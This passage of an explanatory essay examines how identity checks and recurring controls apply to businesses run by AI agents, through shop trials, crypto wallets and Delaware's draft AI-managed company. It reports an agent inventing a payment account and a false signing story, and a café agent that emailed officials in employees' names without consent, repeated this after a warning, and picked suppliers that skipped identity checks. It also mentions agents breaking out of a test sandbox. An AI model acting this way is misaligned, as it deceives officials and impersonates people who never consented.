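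Photographing a storefront for an agent takes an afternoon, while serving as director of its company brings duties that continue after the payment. Workers may also have no way of knowing who hired them. Nearly a third of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit asked the worker to provide identifying evidence, although nobody had verified the requesters' own labels. An AI isn't a legal person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out, so an unpaid worker would have to find the human or company behind it.

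### Five ways to check again

An entry check can't detect a later absence, so detecting one depends on controls that recur. Five kinds of recurring control affect Dana's business.

| Control | Example | What sets it off | What happens if Dana has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed identification | A bank checks the company's owners again | Doubt about the earlier answers, or the bank's own procedures | She can't show her face, but the bank may never ask |
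| Annual certification | A US marketplace reminds busy sellers to confirm their details | The calendar | Software can confirm that nothing has changed |
| Change-of-control report | The IRS requires notice of a new responsible party within 60 days | The change itself | The person who should send the report is missing |
| Transaction monitoring | A bank watches the company's payments | Unusual activity | Steady map sales look normal |
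| Payout hold | A processor delays the company's money | Concern about risk, or an unmet request | The money waits until the processor is satisfied |

Change-of-control reports are the weakest of these against an absent owner, since they rely on people to report their own departure honestly. They work well enough when Dana sells the company, because the buyer wants the records to be right, but hardly at all when she stops opening her mail.

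An annual certification does require a response, but Dana's software could truthfully give the one that a US marketplace asks for. The form would be more useful if the marketplace used it to ask whether the same person still controlled the business, because a false answer would at least be a lie that somebody could later prove.

Transaction monitoring, by contrast, needs no cooperation from the owner and can expose a stand-in whose account suddenly sends all its money abroad. However, it was designed to find suspicious payments, and a business that its owner has abandoned may not make any.

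Asking a person to prove their identity again is the best test of whether they still exist and are willing to appear. It is also the easiest test for a cooperative stand-in to pass, since she can show the same passport every year. This control has weakened in the United States, because banks no longer have to check a company's owners each time it opens a new account.

A payout hold differs from the others because the money stays with the processor if nobody acts, so nobody has to prove that Dana is missing. But the hold depends on the processor asking for something only a human can provide. If a scanned document is enough, Dana's software may already have one on file.

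### Surviving three yearly checks

Suppose Dana disappears and the business faces one check a year, each with a 30 percent chance of catching her absence. The 30 percent is invented for the example. If the checks are independent, the chance that the business survives three of them is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34 percent. It falls to 17 percent after five checks and 3 percent after ten. A mediocre check can therefore be worth repeating. To do as well as three of these, a single check would have to catch 66 percent of absent owners.

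Real checks aren't independent, because whatever gets a business through the first one usually helps with the next. Suppose half of all absent owners leave behind capable software, and each check catches only 10 percent of their businesses. The other half leave an unattended inbox, and each check catches 50 percent of theirs. The first check still catches 30 percent overall. But the share that survives three is now

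(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.427

or about 43 percent. Most of the survivors belong to the first group, so a fourth check would catch only 16 percent of them. In the extreme case, every check catches the same 30 percent of businesses and misses the same 70 percent, and repeating it achieves nothing after the first year.

Checks by different firms can overlap in the same way. A bank, a payment processor and an app store may all examine the same genuine passport, and if it satisfies the first, it will probably satisfy the others. Vong's 13 jobs illustrate this, but his success rate is unknown because nobody has published how many employers turned him down.

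Firms can make their checks less alike by varying what they test. A marketplace might ask a seller for a live face scan one year and an explanation of a recent change in sales the next. Firms can also share results. Mastercard's list of terminated merchants lets other acquirers act on a problem that one acquirer has found, though it doesn't make the first acquirer more likely to find it.

### Stricter entry or lasting liability

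Governments worried about stand-ins can make the entry check harder, or they can hold the named person responsible for what happens later. The cases support the second approach, at least once a check has established that the applicant is a real person using her own name. Fingerprinting and video interviews didn't stop the men who lent their identities. Stricter versions probably wouldn't either, and they would burden every honest applicant, especially those with foreign documents.

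Liability covers the period after the entry check. A director who knows she may have to answer for the company in three years has a reason to read its accounts now, or to refuse the appointment. In Britain, the Insolvency Service can seek a compensation order against a disqualified director whose conduct directly caused a creditor's loss, if the insolvency process didn't repay enough of it. The agency says it can also investigate a shadow director who gave the orders.

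This argument assumes that the stand-in understands the risk and has something to lose, but many have neither the understanding nor the money. One of the three Americans, Audricus Phagnasay, earned at least $3,450 from the scheme, and the court ordered him to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times as much. If he can't pay even a tenth of that, the rest adds no deterrence. John Coffee described this problem for companies, calling it the deterrence trap, but it applies to poor people as well.

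The threat of prison can deter people regardless of their wealth, but only if they know they risk it. Vong told an FBI agent that his contact had described the arrangement as legal. Kurrle said he hadn't known of any link to North Korea. Rubaszko's adviser had an answer ready for the debt. All three had reasons to play down what they knew, so their accounts call for some skepticism, but it is easy to believe that recruiters lie about the danger.

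The stand-in is also usually the person the police can reach, even though the stand-in's share of the money can be small. The three Americans together kept about 5 percent of the salaries their scheme brought in, and Knoot kept about 6 percent of the salaries from his. Eight of the people indicted with the Wangs were still at large when the two men were sentenced in April 2026. A recruiter abroad who loses one stand-in can look for another, and may be little affected by the punishment.

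Holding someone liable still requires an entry check, since nobody can prosecute an unidentified person. Beyond that, it is probably better to invest in controls that don't depend on the stand-in fearing punishment. A payout hold withholds money from whoever is behind the business, even if the person named on the account is penniless or has been deceived. But a mistaken hold can ruin an honest shop within weeks, so the processor needs to answer appeals quickly.

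## AI agents at the same steps

The stand-ins whom courts have punished so far worked for other people, but an AI agent also needs somebody's name to open an account. In 2025 and 2026, several companies gave agents real shops and real money. Press reports mostly covered the agents' mistakes. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they still won't have passports, so the help the agents received is more useful evidence of where a person is still needed.

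### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, so the agent never had to persuade an outside supplier or a bank that it represented a genuine business.

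Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had invented. A person or company must have opened the real account, since US payment apps have to verify their customers' identities. Claudius also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and extra shops in New York and London. Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. Weeks in which the shops lost money became rare.

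Employees also had to correct the agents on the law. Claudius and its chief executive, a second agent, were ready to fix a price for onions they would buy in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 act bans such contracts. Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.

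Most of this help doesn't count as a human touchpoint. No law required a person to fill the fridge, and an AI could pay someone to do that kind of errand through a human-for-hire site. Anthropic had people approve purchases as a precaution, which it could drop at any time. A model with more legal knowledge would not have needed the warning about onions. The job offer does count, because a worker needs an employer who can be made to pay.

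### The AI managed the staff and Andon Labs employed them

Andon Labs faced that problem in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at 7,500 dollars a month and gave Luna 100,000 dollars and a corporate credit card. The rent comes to 270,000 dollars over the lease, so the landlord needed a tenant with far more money than Luna's budget.

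Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that staff had helped with the initial setup, including signing the lease, and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits (SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026)). A better model might handle permits by itself, but it still couldn't be the tenant, because software can't own money or owe rent.

Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and chose two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Under California law, Andon Labs, as the employer, must pay a dismissed worker's final wages immediately and defend any lawsuit claiming that the dismissal was unlawful,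 even though Luna made the decision.

### A café without BankID

Andon Labs' second shop of 2026, a café in Stockholm, is better evidence about an online business because the agent had to deal with strangers through their websites. The café opened in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs again signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

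Swedish companies and public offices commonly ask people to identify themselves with BankID, an electronic ID that banks issue to individual customers. Mona, the AI agent running a café in Stockholm, didn't have one, so it chose suppliers that didn't ask for it, according to tportal's Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. It took a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't require BankID, and it arranged the internet connection by email. Mona had to ask humans for help where BankID was unavoidable, as in registering the business and filing its taxes.

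The identity check therefore stopped the agent at the tax office but not at the electricity company. It also affected what the café paid for power, because Mona accepted the first offer it could sign. A business with no human might often choose suppliers this way, and those with looser identity checks would get more of its orders.

Some public offices didn't require BankID either. Mona applied for outdoor seating through a police website and attached a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted the permit, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to join them. He thinks a human should approve any message that affects outsiders. His complaint is reasonable, because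 a police officer did the checking that nobody at Andon Labs had done.

The alcohol license caused a more serious problem. Mona emailed officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee, apparently reasoning that they would take a real person more seriously. After a warning, it promised not to do this again, but soon sent another email in a different colleague's name. Unlike stand-ins, these employees hadn't agreed to lend their names. An official who received such an email would have had little reason to suspect that the named person hadn't sent it.

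In AP's *The barista is human* (2026), Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The first candidate is the company that operates the café. The café's website names an ordinary Swedish company, Vectorview AB, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Swedish law requires a private company's directors to be natural persons, and a board with fewer than three directors also needs a deputy, so the company legally needs humans even though an AI manages the café.

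The café also still needs someone to fund it. By May, less than $5,000 remained of a starting budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

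### Adam's details

The AI Village, an experiment in which several AI models work on shared computers while the public watches, came closest to Dana's kind of business. In 2025 its organizers told four agents to open competing online stores for merchandise such as T-shirts and stickers. A print-on-demand service would make and ship each item after a customer ordered it, so nobody had to handle stock.

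The AI agents that competed at running four online stores still needed a human at the start. One of the organizers, Adam, gave them his details for "the necessary human verification steps", according to *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an AI Digest post written by one of the agents with corrections from the organizers. The stores made a combined profit of $255 on 44 orders, with almost half of the profit coming from the winner, Claude Opus 4.

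The signup pages also used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people apart from software. Two agents asked for help, and viewers solved the puzzles for them, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. An AI model wrote that summary, which comes with a warning about possible errors and contradicts the other account on the sales of three of the four agents. A third agent, OpenAI's o3, got stuck on a CAPTCHA.

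A CAPTCHA requires about as little of a person as any human touchpoint can. Anyone can solve one without giving a name or becoming responsible for the store, and a more capable model might not need a person to solve it. Adam's details, however, had to match a real person whom the platforms could hold to their terms. He is closer to a willing owner who delegates nearly everything than to a stand-in, because although the agents ran the stores, he knew what they were doing and helped run the project.

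In RepliBench (2025), a set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, AI models could rent computing power from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks.

### Manfred's company

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, which builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had set up its own company. If no human was involved, as the announcement suggests, Manfred got past several touchpoints that stopped the other agents.

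*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports that the AI agent Manfred completed Form SS-4 on the IRS website and received an EIN within seconds. It then opened an FDIC-insured bank account in the name of an LLC and created a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Claw Times, "No human told it what to do next at any step."

These reports aren't independent confirmation. BlockEden.xyz relies on ClawBank's disclosure and on press coverage of it. The claim to be first comes from ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, who qualified it with "to the company's knowledge" in an email to CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site. A published summary of CoinDesk's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto* repeats that the agent acted autonomously. Unchained, another cryptocurrency site, returned to the story in July and credited the facts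 to CoinDesk and the claim of a first to ClawBank.

The accounts also differ on whether Manfred formed a corporation, as Conder said, or an LLC, as BlockEden.xyz describes. The difference matters because a US corporation needs human directors, while an LLC often needs no human manager.

A state filing would settle that question. Conder's software firm is in Kent, Ohio, so Manfred's company may be an Ohio company too. An Ohio LLC's public filing gives its name and its statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, but doesn't have to list the owners. The filing could prove that the company exists and show who signed for it, but not whether a person or a program filled in the form.

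The EIN is the best reason to think a human was involved. The responsible party on the application must be a natural person, and the online system checks for a matching US tax number, which Manfred doesn't have. If the EIN really arrived in seconds, the application almost certainly contained a real person's name and tax number.

How to describe the case depends on who that person was and what they could do. If they could direct the company and spend its money, the application was probably in order and Manfred was doing an owner's paperwork. If they had lent their details but had no control, they were a stand-in and the application was false.

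According to BlockEden.xyz, Manfred provided the identification information that US banking law requires for the bank account, but the blog post doesn't make clear whose information it was. If the bank followed the 2018 rule, it has the name of at least one individual who runs the company.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Was a human needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent formed a company | ClawBank's statement and reports based on it | Someone had to sign the state filing |
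| It obtained an EIN online | The same; the IRS does issue EINs online immediately | Yes, as the responsible party |
| It opened an insured bank account | The same | Yes, as the individual who runs the company |
| It created a wallet | The same | No |
| Nobody directed the steps | Only the developer's account | Nobody outside ClawBank can tell |

In July, after the Manfred demonstration, ClawBank and another firm, Shodai, announced that two agents had agreed a contract for a logo. Conder said it wasn't scripted and that "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." Manfred may have started from a similar instruction. If so, a human decided that there should be a company and the agent worked out how to form one.

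That would still be an achievement, and it is believable because the forms are short and an agent can use a website. But it would show that an AI can do the work of a willing human, not that it can replace her where the law requires a person's name. ClawBank could strengthen its claim by publishing the EIN application with private details removed, a log of the agent's actions, and the bank's confirmation of whom it identified. At the time of the announcement, Manfred was only preparing to trade and had not yet faced a customer dispute, a bank review or a tax return.

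### Forming a company in a conversation

Ordinary founders could buy a similar service by the time of ClawBank's announcement. On 30 April 2026, doola, which sets up US companies for clients worldwide, launched a tool that lets founders form a Wyoming LLC while talking to an AI assistant. According to doola's *Start a U.S. Company in Minutes Without Leaving Claude or Replit* (2026), the assistant asks for the necessary details and passes them to doola's system. The founder then follows a link to pay.

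Doola's tool hands over to the human for payment. The payment shows that somebody has a working card, but it doesn't verify their identity. The firm's bank had to identify the cardholder, though not as the owner of the new LLC. Wyoming doesn't ask who owns the company either, so the LLC could exist before anyone has verified its founder.

doola advertises that founders don't need a US Social Security number. For someone like Marta in Lisbon, "in minutes" therefore applies to the order for the LLC. Her EIN would still take days or weeks, however quickly the assistant filled in the form.

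Meow, a San Francisco startup that offers business accounts, announced on 28 May 2026 that AI agents can use its service to form an LLC, corporation or partnership in any US state. According to the announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), the agent can then open a checking account, issue a card and send an invoice in the same conversation. The service works with several AI models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

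By default, an agent on Meow can't move money on its own. The owner decides whether it may send wires and ordinary bank transfers, and sets per-payment and daily limits. Sensitive steps happen through a secure link instead of in the chat, and Meow logs the agent's actions alongside those of humans.

These limits protect Dana from her own software, but she sets them herself. If she allowed transfers of $1,000 a day and then lost interest in the business, her agent could presumably keep paying suppliers within that limit. Federal law doesn't require an owner to approve each payment, so Meow and its customers decide how long to keep this human step.

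The announcement doesn't specify whose identity Meow checks. However, the accounts are FDIC-insured, so a bank holds the money, and by law that bank must identify at least one natural person for each company. The venture capital firm Archetype acknowledges in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* that the Federal Reserve won't soon recognize agents as financial actors in their own right. According to Archetype, the agent completes the entire application and can upload compliance documents. The agent can therefore submit Dana's passport, but it can't replace Dana as the person the bank identifies.

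Meow has removed most of the typing from an application, but it cannot waive the identity rule, which binds the bank. The Miami Herald wrote that banks had wanted a human to sign and that "That lock just came off." This confuses the person who completes an application with the person named in it.

Meow suggests giving every agent its own LLC and account. If Dana did this for five agents, she would be the responsible party for all five LLCs. The IRS gives each responsible party only one EIN a day, so getting the numbers would take at least five days. Each LLC would also be a new customer of the bank, even though Dana owns them all. FinCEN's February 2026 order wouldn't help, because it covers only further accounts for the same company. The number of human touchpoints would grow with the number of companies, even if each took Dana only a few minutes.

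Agents and owners divide the work the same way in online shops. An agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, can create a store on the e-commerce platform Shopify and have it ready for sale in an afternoon. According to Replit, the store can't collect payments until the Shopify account holder completes payment setup and know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

### A wallet needs no name

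The wallet is the easiest part of Manfred's story to believe, because creating one requires nobody's permission. A cryptocurrency wallet consists of a private key, which is a very long secret number, and a public address calculated from it. Anyone can send tokens to the address, and whoever has the key can spend them. Software can generate the pair in a moment, and no institution issues it, so nobody asks for a passport. Bayern's LLC with no members started from this feature of Bitcoin.

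Suppose Dana's website let the hiker pay for his $48 worth of maps in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. He would send 48 tokens straight to her wallet. Stripe and the acquirer would not be involved in the sale, so they would not ask Dana for anything.

If the maps never arrived, the hiker also couldn't ask his bank for a chargeback, because the bank didn't make the payment. The acquirer wanted to know who Dana was because it might have to cover her refunds. When only the customer can lose money, he is the one who needs to know who the seller is, and he has fewer ways to find out than an acquirer does.

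A business with a wallet can spend its tokens with anyone who accepts them, including some providers of computing power. But Dana's printer, the post office and the IRS want ordinary money. Exchanging tokens for dollars or euros usually brings back the identity check, because most firms that do it have legal duties much like a bank's.

In the United States, FinCEN has classed firms that exchange cryptocurrency for customers as money transmitters since 2013. They must register with FinCEN, verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity, and most states also require a license. They report customers' sales to the IRS on Form 1099-DA, starting with 2025 sales, so they need each customer's name and tax number.

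Crypto exchanges in the EU have had to identify their customers since January 2020. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation now requires them to obtain authorization too, and the last transition period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. If a customer moves more than 1,000 euros between an exchange and a self-hosted wallet, the exchange must assess whether the wallet belongs to the customer. Since January 2026, exchanges have also had to collect customers' details for tax reports that resemble those under DAC7.

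Stablecoin issuers face separate rules. The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. In general, only approved issuers may then issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They will have to back their tokens with reserves of at least equal value, and they will come under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. Since 30 June 2024, the EU has required issuers of stablecoins tied to a single official currency to be banks or licensed electronic money firms.

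The proposed identity checks on issuers' customers would probably miss an AI that only received tokens from other holders. But under the GENIUS Act, issuers must be able to freeze or block tokens when a lawful order requires it. Like a processor's payout hold, this stops the money even if nobody knows who owns the wallet.

Checks on exchanges have gaps too. Some firms ignore the law, and a private buyer may pay for tokens without asking questions. But an AI that sold to a private buyer would still need somewhere to put the dollars. A person who received the dollars in their own bank account and passed them on would be acting as a money mule.

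Cryptocurrency is also available through ordinary services that have already checked the customer's identity. Archetype reports that an agent can move USDC into and out of a Meow account. Dana's agent could pay a supplier's wallet this way without involving her, but only because the bank identified a person when the account was opened.

### Who did what

None of these trials shows that an AI ran a business without a human behind it. In most of them, that human had set up the experiment and took part willingly.

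| Case | Step | What the agent did | What the human did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing human | Renting a shop or café | Planned and ran it | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Willing human | Employing staff at Andon Market | Interviewed, hired and dismissed | Andon Labs became the legal employer |
| Willing human | Buying stock for Project Vend | Found products and prices | Approved purchases |
| Willing human | Buying power and internet for the café | Chose suppliers that didn't ask for BankID | Nothing at the time, though the operating company is bound |
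| Willing human | Registering the café and filing its taxes | Asked for help | Stepped in where BankID was required |
| Willing human | Opening the AI Village stores | Designed and listed products | Adam supplied his details; viewers solved CAPTCHAs |
| Willing human | Forming an LLC through doola | Collects the details | Pays |
| Willing human | Opening an account through Meow | Completes the application | Sets the payment limits; a natural person must pass the bank's check |
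| Willing human | Taking payments through Shopify | Builds the store | Completes KYC |
| Willing human or stand-in | Getting Manfred's EIN and bank account | Completed the applications, according to ClawBank | Almost certainly supplied a name and tax number; whether this person controls the company is unknown |
| Names used without consent | Emailing officials about the café's alcohol license | Wrote in two employees' names | Warned the agent, which did it again |
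| No human needed | Creating a wallet and receiving stablecoins | Can do both alone | Nothing, until someone exchanges the tokens for ordinary money |

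## Delaware's proposed AI-managed company

In the trials so far, AI agents ran shops that belonged to somebody else's company. Delaware officials want to test a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose legal manager would be an AI agent. The proposal is still a draft as of December 2026, so nobody can form an AIC yet.

The work began with a resolution that Governor Matt Meyer signed on 23 July 2025 (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). It directed the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised program in which firms try something new with some rules suspended. The Commission gave the job to a subcommittee (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the Commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches"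 in the state's rules, Government Technology reported. The human touches required for an LLC are little more than a signature and a contact person.

In July 2026 she announced the AIC in *Fortune* with John Nay, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on AI-run companies and now heads Norm Ai, a firm that builds law and regulation into AI systems.

### An AI manager and a single member

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, defines the manager of an AIC as an AI agent that runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company needs no board, officers or employees. It can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

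An AIC has exactly one member, who owns it, puts in the starting money and chooses the agent. If the agent stops working, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the company in the meantime.

An LLC's manager must be a human or a legal person. The draft removes that limit by counting an AI agent as a "person" wherever the word refers to the manager.

In other ways the AIC is stricter than an LLC. Its certificate of formation must name the member, whereas an LLC's owners can stay off the public record. It also dissolves when it has no member, even if its operating agreement says otherwise. Bayern's memberless company depends on an operating agreement that can prevent this dissolution.

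The draft also addresses the problem in *Quoine*, where the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted when a program made a bad trade. The draft presumes that the company knows whatever its agent knows or could work out from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. A model trained on much of the internet could work out a great deal, so a court may have trouble finding a limit to the presumed knowledge.

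Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in an AIC's name, although press accounts usually mention that an AIC could file lawsuits. This restriction undermines the rule that the member owes the company duties of loyalty and care. A member who breached those duties would be the only person entitled to sue over the breach on the company's behalf, unless a court appointed someone to wind the company up.

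### How far the liability shield goes

An ordinary LLC protects its owner from the company's debts, but a court can sometimes set that protection aside if the company was merely the owner's instrument. The AIC's member would get extra protection against claims that the company was the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent. In exchange, the AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized", a requirement that doesn't apply to LLCs.

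Among other tests, an AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $50,000, an AIC with $120,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and $80,000 in debts would pass the cash test but fail the asset test, because its assets would need to exceed $130,000.

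The member loses the liability shield if the company was short of capital when the harm occurred. Even with enough capital, the member is liable for using the company to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, and for allowing business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as "willful" if the person should have recognized it as illegal, even if they did not. But the member must have used the company for the violation, so the member would probably keep the shield if the agent broke the law on its own initiative.

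Another provision could undo much of the shield. The member must keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC with $140,000 and no debts loses a $2 million lawsuit. With the same $50,000 minimum, it would need more than $1.91 million in new capital. Read literally, the draft lets the winner demand that money from the member. A court might read it more narrowly, since otherwise the shield would protect very little. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would provide the intended protection.

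The answer matters less if the member is itself a company with few assets, because the creditor could win against that company and still collect nothing from its owners.

### Inside the sandbox

A committee would decide who may form an AIC. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two AI specialists, and the Secretary would choose two more people. Admission would require six votes, and the Secretary and the six appointees would hold seven. Applicants couldn't appeal a refusal to a court.

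An applicant must describe the test and its risks, list the state rules it wants suspended, prove that it has enough capital, and swear that it can shut the agent down. If the agency that enforces a rule refuses to suspend it, the committee must accept the refusal.

Dana couldn't sell maps to hikers through an AIC, because the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity and not an individual. She could sell to outdoor shops that are companies, but she would first have to tell them who owns the AIC, that it has a liability shield, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain. Shops that went ahead would have to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery.

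The agent must make a signed record of every action it takes, and the owner must keep the business's records for at least two years after the test. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes limits coded into the agent, which it must check before acting. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that an attorney would review the logs. Neither safeguard is in the June draft, so they may come from a later version or from supporting material. The June draft limits an AIC mainly through its statement of purpose, which describes the company's business in reasonable detail.

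The Secretary of State or her designee, who runs the sandbox, can suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved. The grounds include illegal or deceptive conduct, activity outside the company's purpose, and harm to Delaware or its residents. The owner can appeal only to the committee. Separately, a creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC.

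The draft excludes only banking, although Delaware Public Media describes the exclusion as covering financial services generally. Subcommittee members have named financial technology among the fields they hope to admit.

### Thirty, 24 and 36 months

Reports give three different lengths for the experiment because the draft has three separate time limits. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, an invented date, they would run as follows:

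| Period | Length | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | When the bill becomes law | 1 September 2027 at the latest |
| The sandbox | 30 months | When the program opens | 1 March 2030, if preparation takes the full six months |
| One company's test | Up to 24 months | When the AIC gets its registration number | Depends on when it joins |
| The act itself | 36 months | When the bill becomes law | 1 March 2030, unless legislators extend it |

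The act's 36 months consist of six months of preparation and 30 months of testing. A company would have to register by 1 March 2028 to get a full 24 months before that period ended.

WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that organizations would have 30 months to apply, but under the draft the committee decides when applications close. The committee's final report is due within six months of the last test, and the law that requires it may have expired by then.

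### The humans who remain

An AI-managed company would still need several humans. The committee can suspend only Delaware's rules, so federal requirements to name a responsible party and, for a bank account, a control person would still apply.

| Demand | Source | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the certificate of formation | Draft bill | The member, through a human if it is a company; a false statement is perjury |
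| Member representative | Draft bill | Any living human whom the member chooses |
| Contact for the committee | Draft bill | An individual |
| Registered agent | Draft bill | A firm with an individual generally present at its Delaware office |
| Responsible party for the EIN | IRS | A natural person who controls the company |
| Control person for the bank account | Federal bank rule | An individual with significant responsibility for running or directing the company |

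Delaware's proposed AI-managed company would need more human touchpoints than an LLC. A member representative acts for the member, and the registered agent must have the representative's contact details. Representatives agree to be sued in Delaware, but the draft doesn't require them to own anything or understand the business, so a stand-in could fill the role.

According to most accounts of the proposal, including the *Fortune* article, the member can be a person or a company. One part of the draft permits an individual, but the sandbox is open only to entities formed in Delaware. For now, Dana would have to hold her AIC through a company.

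If Dana used her LLC as the member, she would own the LLC and the LLC would own the AIC. But the draft doesn't limit the length of the ownership chain. Her LLC could belong to a string of other companies, and the AIC's certificate would still name only her LLC. She could also sell the LLC without changing the certificate. If the member were a Delaware corporation, it would have human directors, though they could be nominees.

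The draft forbids one AIC from being the member of another, but its wording doesn't stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns an AIC. Dana's LLC and her AIC might even own each other after she left, which resembles one of Bayern's substitutes for the memberless company. The committee would presumably refuse an application that included such a plan, but the owners might change later.

The federal checks extend further up the ownership chain. In the simple case, Dana would be the AIC's responsible party, and its profit would probably go on her own tax return, as her LLC's does. Under the bank's ownership test, she would also count as an owner of the AIC through her LLC.

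The bank's control test fits an AIC badly because the manager is software. Dana could reasonably qualify, since she can replace the agent or close the company through her LLC. A member representative who only forwards mail probably couldn't. If nobody above the AIC exercised any control, then regardless of what Delaware called the company, the bank could not truthfully complete its form.

### The case for and against

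Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready. They think a ban would fail and that, without an American option, the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A registered company would give injured people someone to sue and let officials watch what the agent does.

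According to Spotlight Delaware, subcommittee chair Patrick Callahan also says that agents are already making transactions and that it is unclear who is responsible for their mistakes.

This argument is weaker for an agent that already has an owner, because existing law generally binds the owner to the agent's contracts. The gap does exist for an agent with no owner, but such an agent couldn't form an AIC, which needs a member with money. An operator who wanted anonymity would also have little reason to join a program that requires names, capital and logs. The AIC would therefore mostly attract owners who could already be held responsible under existing law.

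The better argument for the sandbox is that a supervised trial with companies as customers could show how often agents exceed their instructions and whether their logs can be trusted. But an ordinary LLC with a human manager could run much the same trial without special legal protection.

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley thinks the reasons given so far don't justify such a generous shield, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that the state has no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause, and that the public doesn't know which businesses the committee would admit.

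Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state wants to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to take part. Both can be true, since the bill places liability on the AIC and its capital. The member's remaining liability depends on how a court reads the contribution rule.

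State Representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage people to use riskier models. Fasken describes a related objection, that an AI agent lacks a human manager's fear of losing a job, reputation or freedom. The firm also asks whether some AICs should have insurance or a parent company's guarantee. That seems a sensible addition, because a fixed capital minimum will be too low for some businesses and needlessly high for others.

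The July attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents broke out of a test, made "sandbox" an awkward name for Delaware's proposal. Callahan answers that a technical sandbox is a sealed computer system, while Delaware's would be a set of rules with oversight and a time limit. He compares the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code. The distinction is fair, but the rules also rely on technical controls, because the owner must be able to stop the agent and the agent writes the log that officials would use to check on it.

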